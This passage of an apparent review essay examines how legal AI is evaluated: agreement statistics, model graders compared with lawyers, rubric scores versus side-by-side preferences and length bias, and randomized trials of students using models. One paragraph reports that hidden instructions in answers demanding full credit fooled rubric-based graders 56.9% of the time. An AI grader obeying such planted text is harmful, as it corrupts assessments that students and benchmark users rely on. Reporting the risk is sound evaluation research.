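They agree on 80 of the criteria. Each lawyer marks 70% as met, so if they had marked at random at that rate, they would have agreed 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Kappa compares their actual agreement, $p_o$, with this chance agreement, $p_e$:

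$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} = 0.52$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly every criterion is met. If both lawyers had marked 78 criteria as met and two as not met, and had disagreed on the other 20, each marking ten as met, they would still have agreed on 80. But kappa would be only 0.05, because they would hardly ever have agreed on which criteria the answers failed.

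For grades with many levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Others report correlations, which show whether two graders' marks rise and fall together. A correlation doesn't measure how strictly each grader marks, so it can be perfect even if one grader always gives three points more than the other. Such a gap could change which models pass an exam, even though it wouldn't change their ranking.

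### Model graders compared with lawyers

For *LexRubric*, three legal experts marked six models' answers to 50 of the benchmark's Chinese-law questions. The model grader, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with an expert on 79% of criteria on average, with a kappa of 0.59. Nagl lists the experts' agreement with one another as unreported. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the kappa of 0.59 reflects a mediocre grader or criteria that are hard to apply.

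The experts may also have rushed their marking. For each question, an expert earned about $1.50 for marking six answers, which required more than 100 verdicts if the rubric was of average length. Experts who wrote a reference answer and rubric earned at least $44.

The *LexRubric* grader did better at ranking, putting 90% of model pairs in the same order as the experts did. Three other model graders agreed with it on about 99% of pairs, though their comparison covered all 18 models, including a few so weak that almost any grader would put them last. Agreement among model graders is easy to measure, but it can't replace a check against lawyers, because the graders might all make the same mistakes.

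*PLawBench* used three experts' marks to choose Gemini 3 Pro from three candidate graders. Gemini later graded its own answers as well as other models'. Its marks correlated with the experts' at 0.81 on case analysis, 0.72 on drafting and 0.86 on consultation. GPT-5.1 did just as well on case analysis but reached only 0.47 on consultation, so a grader that agrees with experts on one kind of legal work may not agree with them on another. The samples may have been very small, since they covered at least 10% of the questions in each domain, which for drafting could mean as few as four.

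LeMAJ, a model grader that needs no reference answer, splits an answer into separate legal points and checks each one against the source material. Its marks for correctness correlated with experts' at 0.70 on LegalBench data but only 0.26 on its developers' own data. The experts' agreement with one another on correctness rose from 0.77 to 0.88 when they also marked the points separately.

The U.S. exam study by Cope and colleagues (2026) covered four law-school finals and 205 student scripts. According to Nagl, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric, and less strongly when it had only a bare prompt. Asking the model for a separate score on each element of the rubric didn't help. The researchers examined the largest discrepancies and found errors by both the professor and the model.

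GPT-5's grades had a correlation of 0.93 with one professor's, but they might agree less with other professors' grades. The same professor wrote the rubric and set the grades, so the model mostly had to apply that person's standards. A school wants this for an exam, but in a benchmark it means that a faithful grader will reproduce one lawyer's views, including any that most lawyers reject.

| Study | Model grader with lawyers | Lawyers with each other |
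|---|---|---|
| *PLawBench* | Correlation 0.72–0.86 | Correlation 0.84–0.88 (each expert with the experts' mean) |
| *LexRubric* | Kappa 0.59 | Not reported |
| Legal Research Bench | Kappa 0.71–0.73 (with the majority) | Kappa 0.64 (in pairs) |
| LEXam (Swiss law exams) | Passed a test for replacing an expert | Weighted kappa 0.49 |
| LeMAJ | Correlation 0.26 or 0.70 | 0.77, or 0.88 on separate points |
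| Cope and colleagues | Correlation 0.78–0.93 | One regraded question |

On the one exam question that a professor regraded, the two human gradings were closer to each other than to the model's, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The rows use different measures, so they can't be used to rank the graders. Even within a row, the two figures may not be comparable. In *PLawBench*, each expert's own mark is part of the mean, which makes the experts look more consistent than they were. In Legal Research Bench, the method favours the model.

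### Why a majority is easier to match

Suppose three lawyers and a model mark yes-or-no criteria, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two lawyers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

A majority of the three lawyers is right more often than any one of them, because two must make the same mistake to produce a wrong verdict:

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

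The model agrees with the majority when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.9 \times 0.972 + 0.1 \times 0.028 \approx 0.88$$

So the model appears six points better than the lawyers, 88% to 82%, although it is equally accurate. A model that was right only 84% of the time would still reach the lawyers' 82% agreement. The comparison instead favors the lawyers if each is compared with a majority that includes her own vote, since she would then agree with it 91% of the time.

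Drozdov and colleagues compared models with attorneys to choose the grader for Legal Research Bench. Three attorneys and three models marked 341 criteria on 45 answers. The models agreed with the attorneys' majority on 86.5% to 87.4% of the criteria, and the attorneys agreed with one another on 83.4%. Drozdov and colleagues conclude that all three models met or exceeded the human baseline.

Their paper describes the 83.4% in one place as each attorney's agreement with the majority, and in the caption to the results as agreement between pairs of attorneys. The caption is probably right, because it also notes that false passes and false fails are undefined for the attorneys, and they would be defined if the majority were the standard.

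If errors were independent, 83.4% agreement between pairs of attorneys would mean each attorney was right about 91% of the time. An equally accurate model would then agree with the majority on about 89% of the criteria. The three models agreed slightly less often than that, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because lawyers tend to disagree about the same debatable criteria. The three attorneys must have split on about 85 of the 341 criteria. GPT-5.4, the grader that Drozdov and colleagues chose, could have agreed with an individual attorney anywhere from 79% to 88% of the time, depending on how it marked those 85. The attorneys agreed with each other 83.4% of the time, which is in the middle of that range, so we can't tell from these percentages whether the model was better or worse than another attorney. Comparing the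 model with each attorney in turn would settle this without any new marking.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly higher kappa than GPT-5.4, but it was too strict. It wrongly failed 9.7% of the criteria and wrongly passed 2.9%, against 7.0% and 5.6% for GPT-5.4. Preferring GPT-5.4, the more balanced grader, was a good decision for an all-pass benchmark, where one wrongly failed criterion is enough to fail a complete answer.

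The all-pass score depends on verdicts on whole answers, where the models no longer appear to have an advantage. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority on 86.7% of whole answers, and the attorneys agreed with one another on 87.9%, a difference of less than one answer out of 45. This is decent evidence that the grader is roughly as reliable as an attorney on this benchmark, but not that it is more reliable.

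LEXam used a fairer method, the alternative annotator test. It leaves out each expert in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining experts at least as well as the omitted one did. LEXam's grader passed, but the three experts had a weighted kappa of only 0.49, and the test is easier to pass when experts disagree with one another.

Judging by BenGER's figures, its model grader agreed with its human reviewers about as closely as another reviewer would have. The model's marks correlated at 0.76 with the average of three reviewers' marks. Given the reviewers' reliability of 0.63, a fourth reviewer of the same quality would be expected to correlate with that average at about 0.73.

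### The Polish judgments

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) describes three judgments, each written by a different model under exam conditions, for the entrance exam to Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. To pass, a judgment needed 50 points and no fundamental errors. A committee failed all three, but GPT-4o praised them when it graded them using the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

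| Judgment written by | Legal provisions, out of 30: committee | Legal provisions, out of 30: GPT-4o | Total out of 100: committee | Total out of 100: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o was far too generous and failed to distinguish between the judgments. The committee's marks for the best and worst judgments differed by 29 points, while GPT-4o's differed by only five, so subtracting 50 points from every mark would not have fixed its grading.

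The committee and GPT-4o disagreed most about the law. The committee gave no points for legal provisions because the models mostly repeated provisions from the case description, applied others wrongly, or cited articles that don't exist. GPT-4o gave each of the three judgments 28 points out of 30. Their scores for language were much closer: GPT-4o gave each judgment eight points out of ten, and the committee gave seven, seven and three.

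The judgments' polished style is the most likely explanation. Karp and colleagues report that even the committee at first thought the judgments looked legally sound, and found the faults only on closer reading. GPT-4o commented mostly on surface features, which suggests that its assessment was based only on how the judgments first appeared.

This is strong evidence against letting a model award broad marks for legal quality, even with the right answer in front of it, but weaker evidence against rubrics of yes-or-no criteria. Under the 30-point criterion, the grader gave a single score for whether the laws in the judgment existed, were necessary and applied to the case. A task rubric would have had a separate criterion for each required provision, making it much harder to give 28 points to a judgment that contained none of them. The evidence also comes from only three judgments and a grader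 that is now well out of date. The committee probably knew that models had written the texts, which may have made it stricter.

### The Thai minority reading

In a Thai study that Nagl reviews, three bar examiners and 26 model graders marked 15 exam essays written by people and models. The examiners agreed fairly well where the official grading rules were explicit (0.75 on a scale similar to kappa), but their agreement across all the essays was only 0.36.

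The examiners disagreed on points that the rules did not address. Two interpreted the rules one way, and the third interpreted them in a different but also defensible way. Of the 26 model graders, 22 gave scores at or near the majority's, and none reproduced the third examiner's interpretation.

By the usual test of agreement with the majority, 22 out of 26 is a good result. But if the minority reading is defensible, the graders' near-unanimity is misleading. A bar association that replaced its three examiners with three of these models would see much less disagreement, so it might conclude that the rules were clear and miss that they needed rewriting.

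The same problem affects benchmarks that use several model graders, as Artificial Analysis does for Harvey's agent tasks. Averaging reduces errors that only one grader makes, but it doesn't correct a view that all the graders share, and the Thai result suggests that models from different developers can share one. One remedy is to record the range of marks that lawyers consider acceptable and count a grader as right if its mark falls within that range. Nagl cites research from outside law in which graders performed up to 31% worse when researchers had selected them by forcing each item to have a single correct label.

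The Thai examiners disagreed about how to grade the same essay, so the study doesn't show how a model grader would treat an unexpected but defensible solution.

### Nagl's review of model graders

Nagl's review, which covers work up to 12 October 2026, compares 19 evaluations of automatic graders on open-ended legal answers. The best direct evidence for his view that a task rubric helps a model grader more than anything else comes from two sets of exams. One is the U.S. study by Cope and colleagues. The other is a German study in which GPT-5 graded student scripts with and without the sample solution and the grading scheme:

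| Exam | Weighted kappa with neither | Weighted kappa with both |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Public law | 0.58 | 0.91 |

The grading scheme helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution did. In public law, the model's agreement with the instructor reached 0.91, the same as the teaching assistants'. But those figures seem to come from only 16 scripts, and the same materials made GPT-5.1's agreement worse. Studies in medicine and other fields also favour task rubrics, so Nagl's conclusion is probably right in general, but a benchmark's developers can't assume it holds for their own grader without checking.

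Nagl also finds that many benchmarks have hardly been validated. Magis-Bench compared its grader only with other model graders. A similar Brazilian benchmark tested its grader on three candidates' scripts, all of which had passed, so the results can't show whether the grader would recognise a failing answer. Harvey published no agreement figures when it launched BigLaw Bench or LAB.

Model graders can also be manipulated by instructions hidden in an answer, such as a demand for full credit. Nagl cites a study in which such attacks on rubric-based graders succeeded 56.9% of the time on average. This is an obvious risk when students know that a model will mark their work. It matters less for a benchmark, because the developers of the tested models would gain little from a trick that anyone reading the answers could see.

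Nagl discloses an interest in these conclusions. He works on rubric-based graders and is preparing a study of one for German law exams. Five of the works he cites are his own, including BenGER. He was also the only person who rated the strengths and weaknesses of each grading method. To limit bias, he recorded the same information about every study. Several of his findings are unwelcome to anyone who builds such graders.

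The most troubling gap is the lack of any test of how graders handle defensible alternatives or follow-on errors, because ordinary validation would barely reveal a problem with either. If 5% of answers took a defensible route that the rubric's author hadn't foreseen, and the grader failed every one, its overall agreement with lawyers would fall by at most five percentage points, and it could still appear to agree with them as well as another lawyer does.

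Nagl proposes testing graders on altered versions of real answers, after deciding how each change should affect the score. For the homeowner's question, a tester could take an answer that argues for the discovery date and rewrite it to argue equally well for the completion date. If both dates are defensible, the score should stay the same. To test how graders treat follow-on errors, the tester could rewrite the answer under the wrong state's law. The answer should then lose only the points for choosing the state and any further deduction fixed beforehand. If it also misstated the second state's limitation period, the score should fall again, because that mistake doesn't follow from the first.

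## Rubric scores compared with side-by-side preferences

A lawyer may find it hard to decide whether a memo deserves 70 points or 75, but easy to say which of two memos she would rather send. Some evaluators therefore replace rubrics with pairwise comparisons, in which a grader reads two answers and picks the better one. Combining many of these choices produces a ranking.

### The JudgmentBench experiment

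Yang and colleagues at Stanford, Snorkel AI and Harvey tested whether rubric scores or side-by-side preferences better identify good legal work. To get answers whose quality they knew in advance without relying on either method, they had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 BigLaw Bench tasks at three levels. The prompts asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

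The levels were deliberately close. In a preliminary check, GPT-5.4 picked the higher of two neighbouring levels 67% to 69% of the time. Some other ways of creating the levels raised this to as much as 90%, but they would have made the comparisons too easy.

Fifty-one practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience took part. Eleven came from two large U.S. firms, and 40 were recruited through Snorkel AI. On each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or compared them in three pairs. Lawyers alternated between the methods and never used both on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

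### Two measures of success

The first measure pools all the lawyers' judgments on a task into one ranking. With rubrics, the ranking comes from the average score at each level. With comparisons, it comes from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each level a strength $\theta$ that best explains how often it won:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B}}$$

Yang and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between this ranking and the intended one. The correlation is 1 if all three levels are in the intended order, 0.5 if two adjacent levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. It averages zero for random rankings.

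The second measure, the win rate, is the share of individual judgments in which the higher level's answer was preferred or got more points. Tied rubric scores count as half a win.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The pooled comparisons ranked excellent responses above intermediate ones on 29 of the 30 tasks, while the average rubric scores did so on only 17, barely more than the 15 expected by chance.

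The correlations make the gap look larger than it would be for someone relying on a single lawyer. Lawyers compared each pair of levels about 17 times per task. If each lawyer independently had a 67% chance of choosing the higher level, the majority of 17 would choose it about 93% of the time. Pooling turns fairly unreliable individual choices into a nearly perfect ranking. It helps rubric scores less if the rubric rewards the wrong things, because adding graders only measures those things more precisely.

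The time saving also depends on the number of answers. Three answers require three scores or three comparisons, but $n$ answers require $n$ scores or $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. At these median times, comparing every pair is slower than scoring once there are more than about six answers. For the 13 models that Drozdov and colleagues tested, comparing every pair would take about two and a half hours per question, against one hour for scoring. Evaluators can save time by comparing only some of the pairs, and side-by-side comparison also avoids the hours that lawyers spend writing a rubric.

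### The effect of length

The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so always choosing the longer answer would have recovered the intended order almost perfectly. A typical excellent answer was twice as long as an intermediate one.

The lawyers were not simply doing this, since they chose the higher level only 66.9% of the time. They also chose it about as often when the answers differed little in length as when they differed a lot. But length may still have influenced them. In half of the pairs, one answer was longer by at least about 600 words, and a lawyer reading 250 words a minute could read only about 480 words in the median time. Each lawyer saw each answer in two of the three pairs, which saved some reading, but many must have skimmed.

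To examine this, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge revised versions of 300 pairs they had judged earlier. Each excellent answer stayed the same, but the model rewrote the other answer to be longer than the excellent one by the same number of words it had been shorter. For example, a 600-word answer paired with a 1,000-word excellent answer would grow to about 1,400 words. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

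They interpret this drop with a simple model, in which $L$ is the part of the advantage that goes with length and $Q$ is the rest:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving these gives $L = 0.133$ and $Q = 0.070$. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 94%. This calculation is valid only if being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and if the rewriting changed nothing else that matters. The second assumption is doubtful, so the 66% is not an estimate of bias. A language model that has to write 800 more words may add useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were right to prefer the new version.

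It does weaken the case for comparisons, though. Under the same model, an excellent answer would win 57.0% of the time if the two answers were equally long, which is close to the 54.2% for rubrics in the main experiment. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the follow-up used a selection of pairs and longer answers may also earn more rubric points. But after accounting for length, the study provides little firm evidence that lawyers recognise quality better by comparing answers than by scoring them with rubrics.

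Another reason for doubt is that the most experienced lawyers, those with at least 20 years in practice, chose the higher level in only 55.7% of comparisons. There were just seven of them, so this could be chance, but it could also mean that the excellent answers were not much better.

### Why the rubric scores barely differed

When Yang and colleagues compared the points that two answers earned on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Even when an excellent answer was compared with an intermediate one, the excellent answer earned more points on a criterion 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time.

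This is less surprising because one capable model wrote all the answers from the same documents. They probably shared many points, and a criterion that checks only whether a point is present can't distinguish between answers that include it. Harvey also wrote the rubrics in 2024 to measure how much of a lawyer's work a model could do, not to distinguish between three drafts by a much stronger model.

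Nagl objects that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers. He adds that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, while real answers differ in which issues they cover, a difference that rubrics are good at detecting. Yang and colleagues tried mixed answers, strong on some qualities and weaker on others, and still found that comparisons did better, by 58% to 45%. But GPT-5.4 did the grading in that test, so lawyers might have responded differently.

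GPT-5.4's rubric scores in the main experiment show a separate problem with deductions:

| Level | Average points earned | Average deductions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | −1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | −2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | −3.0 | 7.3 |

The excellent answers earned the most points but also lost the most to deductions, and they finished last. Without deductions, GPT-5.4 scored excellent answers above intermediate ones on 25 of the 30 tasks, up from 11. So the positive criteria helped distinguish the levels, although longer answers could earn more points just by including more material. Removing deductions from the lawyers' scores raised the number of such tasks only from 17 to 19.

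The deductions may have been correct, since a longer answer has more room for irrelevant material and invented facts. If GPT-5.4 was penalising real faults, the label "excellent" may have been wrong.

All eight model graders in the study did better with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher level in 89.0% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers, but its rubric scores favoured the higher level only 46.5% of the time. A grader that simply chose the longer answer could do as well on the comparison test.

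### What a preference leaves out

Suppose two answers to the homeowner's question about her failed wall both give the wrong deadline. Lawyers might reasonably rank first the one that is clearer and cites a real statute, but she would still lose her claim if she relied on it. Under a rubric, both answers would lose points, with the wrong deadline given as the reason.

Nagl objects to bare preferences mainly because they are relative. They rank an answer among others but give no reasons tied to criteria, no feedback, and no grade that stays the same when the competing answers change. A law school can't justify failing a student by saying her classmates wrote better. A developer who learns that lawyers prefer a rival's product still doesn't know whether to improve the research or the drafting in their own. Nagl concludes that comparisons, as evaluators use them today, suit leaderboards better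 than exams. Yang and colleagues also see continuing value in rubrics, because people can audit the result one criterion at a time.

In *LegalBench2*, Guha (2026) argues that much legal work is better or worse rather than right or wrong, and that experts may reasonably disagree about which of two answers is better. His benchmark ranks answers by the preferences of several attorneys, on tasks from transactions, litigation, legal aid and other fields. He also proposes separate leaderboards for individual attorneys, which would preserve disagreements that a single rubric or an average hides. Relying on attorneys' preferences makes sense for a negotiating strategy or the tone of a letter, but much less for a limitation period, which a court will apply regardless of which answer an attorney preferred.

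### The law professors' study

JudgmentBench compared models only with themselves, whereas *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people. Sixteen contract law professors at 14 U.S. law schools wrote questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. In one question, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swim to Alcatraz, then shouts "I REVOKE!" when the swimmers are halfway there.

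Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written. They were told to spend no more than about three minutes on each and to avoid research if possible. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered all 40 questions. NotebookLM had access to the textbook that all the professors used. The professors then compared anonymised pairs of answers, never including their own, and chose the one they would rather give a student. They could not declare a tie.

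The models won 75.3% of their comparisons with professors, and every judge chose the models more often than not. Stanford University (2026) announced this result alongside a total of 2,918 comparisons, but that total appears to include pairs in which models wrote both answers, so the 75.3% probably covers fewer. Individual professors won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with the models, so the best professor roughly matched the models.

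Judges could also flag an answer as likely to harm a student's learning. Salinas and colleagues found that the share of judges who flagged an answer averaged 3.5% for the models' answers and 12.1% for the professors'. One professor's rate was almost 40%, but leaving that person out would lower the professors' average only to about 10%.

These flags are opinions, and the study did not score legal accuracy separately. It could have, since the professors labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer. For the swimming race question, a rubric with two or three criteria could have shown how often each side got the law wrong.

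Salinas and colleagues controlled answer length more carefully than the main JudgmentBench experiment did. They told the models to write 50 to 108 words, or up to 155 if a question needed it, and based these limits on the length of the professors' own sample answers. They also measured seven text features, including length, readability and signs of confidence. Only length was significantly associated with winning, and more readable answers tended to lose. But the models won more often than the seven features together predicted.

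This is decent evidence that the professors liked the content of the models' answers as well as their style. It isn't conclusive, because counts of words and phrases can miss much of what makes writing seem polished, and nobody reversed the lengths here, as Yang and colleagues did in their study.

The professors were also at a disadvantage, because the researchers suggested that they imagine a line of waiting students and a faculty meeting to get to while writing their sample answers. The study shows that models write better quick answers than most of these professors, but it can't show who would write the better answer given an hour. It also didn't measure whether students learned more.

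Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors applied a shared professional standard, because they agreed with each other more often than a general preference for the models' answers would explain. As a rough baseline, two judges who each chose the model's answer at random 75% of the time would agree on 62.5% of pairs. The professors agreed on about 77% of pairs for policy questions but only about 65% for hypothetical cases, so by this measure the evidence for a shared standard is much stronger for policy questions.

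The researchers then used Meta's Llama-4 Maverick to rank more systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first. They had checked that Maverick agreed with the majority of the other professors as often as the best-matched professor did. This is a fair test, like the one LEXam's grader passed. But all the answers in it came from professors or the two Google systems, so it doesn't show that Maverick can distinguish between closely matched models made by other developers.

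### BigLaw Bench: Arena

Companies use comparisons to choose between versions of their products. For BigLaw Bench: Arena, Harvey has lawyers read two answers to a task, vote for one or declare a tie, and explain their choice. Between three and ten lawyers review each pair of answers. Together, the lawyers cast tens of thousands of votes a month. Comparing every pair of five systems on 100 tasks, with five lawyers per comparison, requires 5,000 votes, which would take 160 hours at JudgmentBench's median speed.

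Harvey converts the votes into Elo scores, a rating system that chess players use. If two systems have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. In a run from September 2025, one system was rated 1500 and another 1469, which implies that lawyers would prefer the first about 54% of the time. A third system was rated 1467, almost level with the second, although lawyers had preferred the second to the third in 57% of direct comparisons. The third had done better than the second against the weakest system, which raised its rating.

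Harvey acknowledges that Elo ignores the margin of victory, so a system that is always slightly better gets the same rating as one that is always far better. To recover some of this information, Harvey's staff sort the lawyers' explanations into categories such as trust and presentation. Praise for clear citations counts towards trust. The explanations help show why lawyers preferred one answer, but they don't create a fixed standard, because each lawyer decides what to mention.

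The explanations also show that the lawyers didn't always prefer longer answers. "Deep research" systems write exceptionally detailed answers, and the lawyers praised their depth but often preferred answers from other systems.

In November 2025, Harvey reported that lawyers preferred its assistant to Claude 4.5 in 70% of comparisons. Harvey's *How We Use ELO Scores to Build Better Legal AI* reports a preference rate of more than 70% against generic foundation models. Harvey ran the comparisons itself, and its description of Arena doesn't mention hiding the systems' names from the voters. *Thomson* (2026), which describes a language model of that name, reports a comparison with better protection against bias. Legal experts judged answers in random order without knowing which system had written them. The experts also wrote their own questions, so the test included the routine work that benchmarks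 tend to leave out, but there was less control over which topics it covered.

### Combining the two methods

One way to combine the methods is to give the grader criteria but ask for a preference. *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), a study of how models search legal documents, had a model compare two anonymised answers on five criteria, ranked from factual correctness as the most important to clarity as the least. An answer with one wrong fact was supposed to lose to one with none. The grader judged each pair in both orders, which helps reveal a bias towards whichever answer comes first. But it received no reference answer, so it had little basis for judging factual correctness. For a later set of 20 questions, the researchers used a grader with a reference answer instead.

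Criteria written for the task don't guarantee an improvement either. Nagl reports that in the U.S. exam study by Cope and colleagues, GPT-5 did no better when it used the professor's rubric to compare scripts than when it used the rubric to score them.

Another option is to compare each new answer with a few sample answers whose grades are already known, and to give a reason for each criterion. An answer judged better than the 60-point sample but worse than the 70-point one would get a grade between them, regardless of who else took the test. Nagl lists these anchored comparisons as untested.

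Comparisons can also improve a rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest deriving criteria from lawyers' preferences, which could reveal qualities that the rubric's author didn't think to list. The hallucination check in LAB-AA came about in a similar way. However, a rubric built this way could also end up rewarding length.

A benchmark could instead use both methods in sequence. Graders would first use a short rubric to reject answers with serious errors, such as a wrong deadline or an invented case, and lawyers would then compare the rest in pairs. This would keep a well-written but dangerous answer from winning and leave fewer pairs to compare. To test whether lawyers need the first step, researchers could put a wrong deadline into the more polished of two equally long answers and see how many lawyers still prefer it.

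## Trials of people doing legal work with and without a model

A lawyer who gets a draft memo from a model can correct its errors, miss them or add new ones. A trial scores the memo she hands in rather than the model's draft, which is what a benchmark scores. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose who gets the model, so a large difference between the two groups' work is probably due to the model.

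Suppose a model gets a share $e$ of its points wrong. The user corrects a share $c$ of those errors, and also changes a share $b$ of the correct points into wrong ones. Then

$$\text{errors in the finished work} = e(1-c) + (1-e)b$$

A benchmark measures how often a model is wrong, but not how often users catch its errors. Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of points, but its errors are obvious and users catch 70% of them. Another is wrong on 5%, but its errors are subtle and users catch only 20%. If users add no errors of their own, 3% of the points are still wrong with the first model and 4% with the second, so the model with the worse score leads to better work.

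### GPT-4 and law students

*AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), an early experiment, tested students on law school exams with and without GPT-4's help. GPT-4 significantly raised scores on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. With its help, students at the bottom of the class improved a great deal, while those at the top did worse.

Choi and Schwarcz also graded exams that GPT-4 wrote alone. With basic prompts it performed like a mediocre student, but with the best prompts it outscored even the average student who used it. Those students may have made its good answers worse, or written worse prompts than the researchers did.

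The first randomized trial followed in the summer of 2023. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, had 59 students at the University of Minnesota do four tasks after about two hours of video training. Each student used GPT-4 on two tasks and no AI on the other two. For each task, one researcher graded all the work with a rubric, without knowing who had used GPT-4.

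| Task | Time limit | Change in grade (4.0 scale) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint for a federal lawsuit | 5 hours | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| House-painting contract | 2 hours | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | 1 hour | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Memo on a product warning | 5 hours | −0.07 | −11.8% |

Only the contract showed a statistically significant gain in quality, about two thirds of the step from a B to a B+. The time savings were much larger. This may be partly because students were told to imagine a client who was worried about fees and to stop once they would be comfortable giving the work to a supervising attorney, which gave them a reason to hand in a decent draft early. If they had been told to use all the available time, the same help might have produced better work and saved less time.

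### A reasoning model and a legal research product

In a larger trial in late 2024, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (*AI-Powered Lawyering*, 2026) tested two newer tools by giving students either OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, or vLex's Vincent AI, which searches legal sources. The 127 students came from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan (LawNext, *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve*, 2025). They did six tasks, including drafting a non-disclosure agreement, writing a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint.

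The researchers randomly sorted the students into three groups and rotated the tools, so each student did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent AI and two without AI. Law professors graded the work blind. These are the results in the 2025 working paper, as LawNext reports them:

| Compared with no AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, on four of six tasks | +10% to +28% | +8% to +15% |
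| Time, on five of six tasks | −12% to −28% | −14% to −37% |
| Productivity | +34% to +140% | +38% to +115% |
| Hallucinations in the students' work | 11 | 3 |

A memo's overall quality score could rise without any improvement in its legal content. According to AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), the trial's public registration, the professors used rubrics to give one to seven points each for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism. Overall quality is the average of the five scores. Suppose a memo written without AI would get four points on each. A tool that added one point each for organization, clarity and professionalism would raise the average to 4.6, a gain of 15%, even if accuracy and analysis stayed the same.

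LawNext reports that most of the improvement was in those three qualities and that the evidence on accuracy was mixed. But o1-preview also improved legal analysis on three tasks, which GPT-4 had not clearly done in the earlier trial.

The productivity figures are less useful. The researchers defined productivity as quality divided by minutes, so a worthless memo that scores one point and takes one minute counts as more productive than a perfect memo that takes an hour. The gains also look too large. Even if o1-preview's best results for quality and time came from the same task, average quality per average minute would rise by only 78% (1.28 ÷ 0.72), well short of the reported 140%. The researchers may have averaged the students' individual ratios, so a few very fast students could have raised the result a lot. The journal version gives a range of 50% to 130% for both tools together.

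Students completed about 254 pieces of work with each tool, so the hallucination counts are low. If the tools were equally prone to these errors, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur by chance about 6% of the time. According to the abstract of the working paper, also titled *AI-Powered Lawyering*, students' work with Vincent AI contained roughly as many hallucinations as work done without AI.

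These counts include only the errors still in the finished work. The tools may have produced few hallucinations, or they may have produced many that the students removed. The difference matters a lot to a lawyer in a hurry, and researchers could tell which happened by saving the tools' original answers.

The researchers registered the trial about six weeks after the students finished, so the registration is not evidence that they chose their measures before collecting the data. Neither tool improved the non-disclosure agreement, although contract drafting had been GPT-4's best task in the earlier trial. Each trial included only one contract, so it is too early to say whether these tools improve contract drafting.

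### Revising with a model

In a 2026 trial described in Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues had about 100 law students summarise a set of legal sources, apply them to a client's problem and then revise the resulting memo. Only one group could use AI for the summary, and its summaries were 50% to 70% better. Nobody could use AI for the client's problem, but the students who had used it for the summary still did better.

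The researchers suggest that AI gave these students a firmer grasp of the law, which would ease concerns about lawyers losing their skills. But if the students kept their summaries for the second stage, they may just have had better notes.

Everyone then used AI to revise. Weak drafts often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse. Schwarcz, one of the researchers, thinks that tired or hurried students may have deferred to the model too much, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*

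Noisy grading could produce the same pattern. Some drafts score well partly because the grader was generous, and their scores will tend to fall when they are regraded. If a grade has a reliability of about 0.6, as a single law professor's did in the 1968 study, a draft that scored ten points above average would, on average, score only six above when regraded unchanged. Weak drafts would seem to improve for the same reason. Separating this effect from real damage would require a group of students who revised without AI, and Minnesota Law's account doesn't mention one.

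### Checking default judgments

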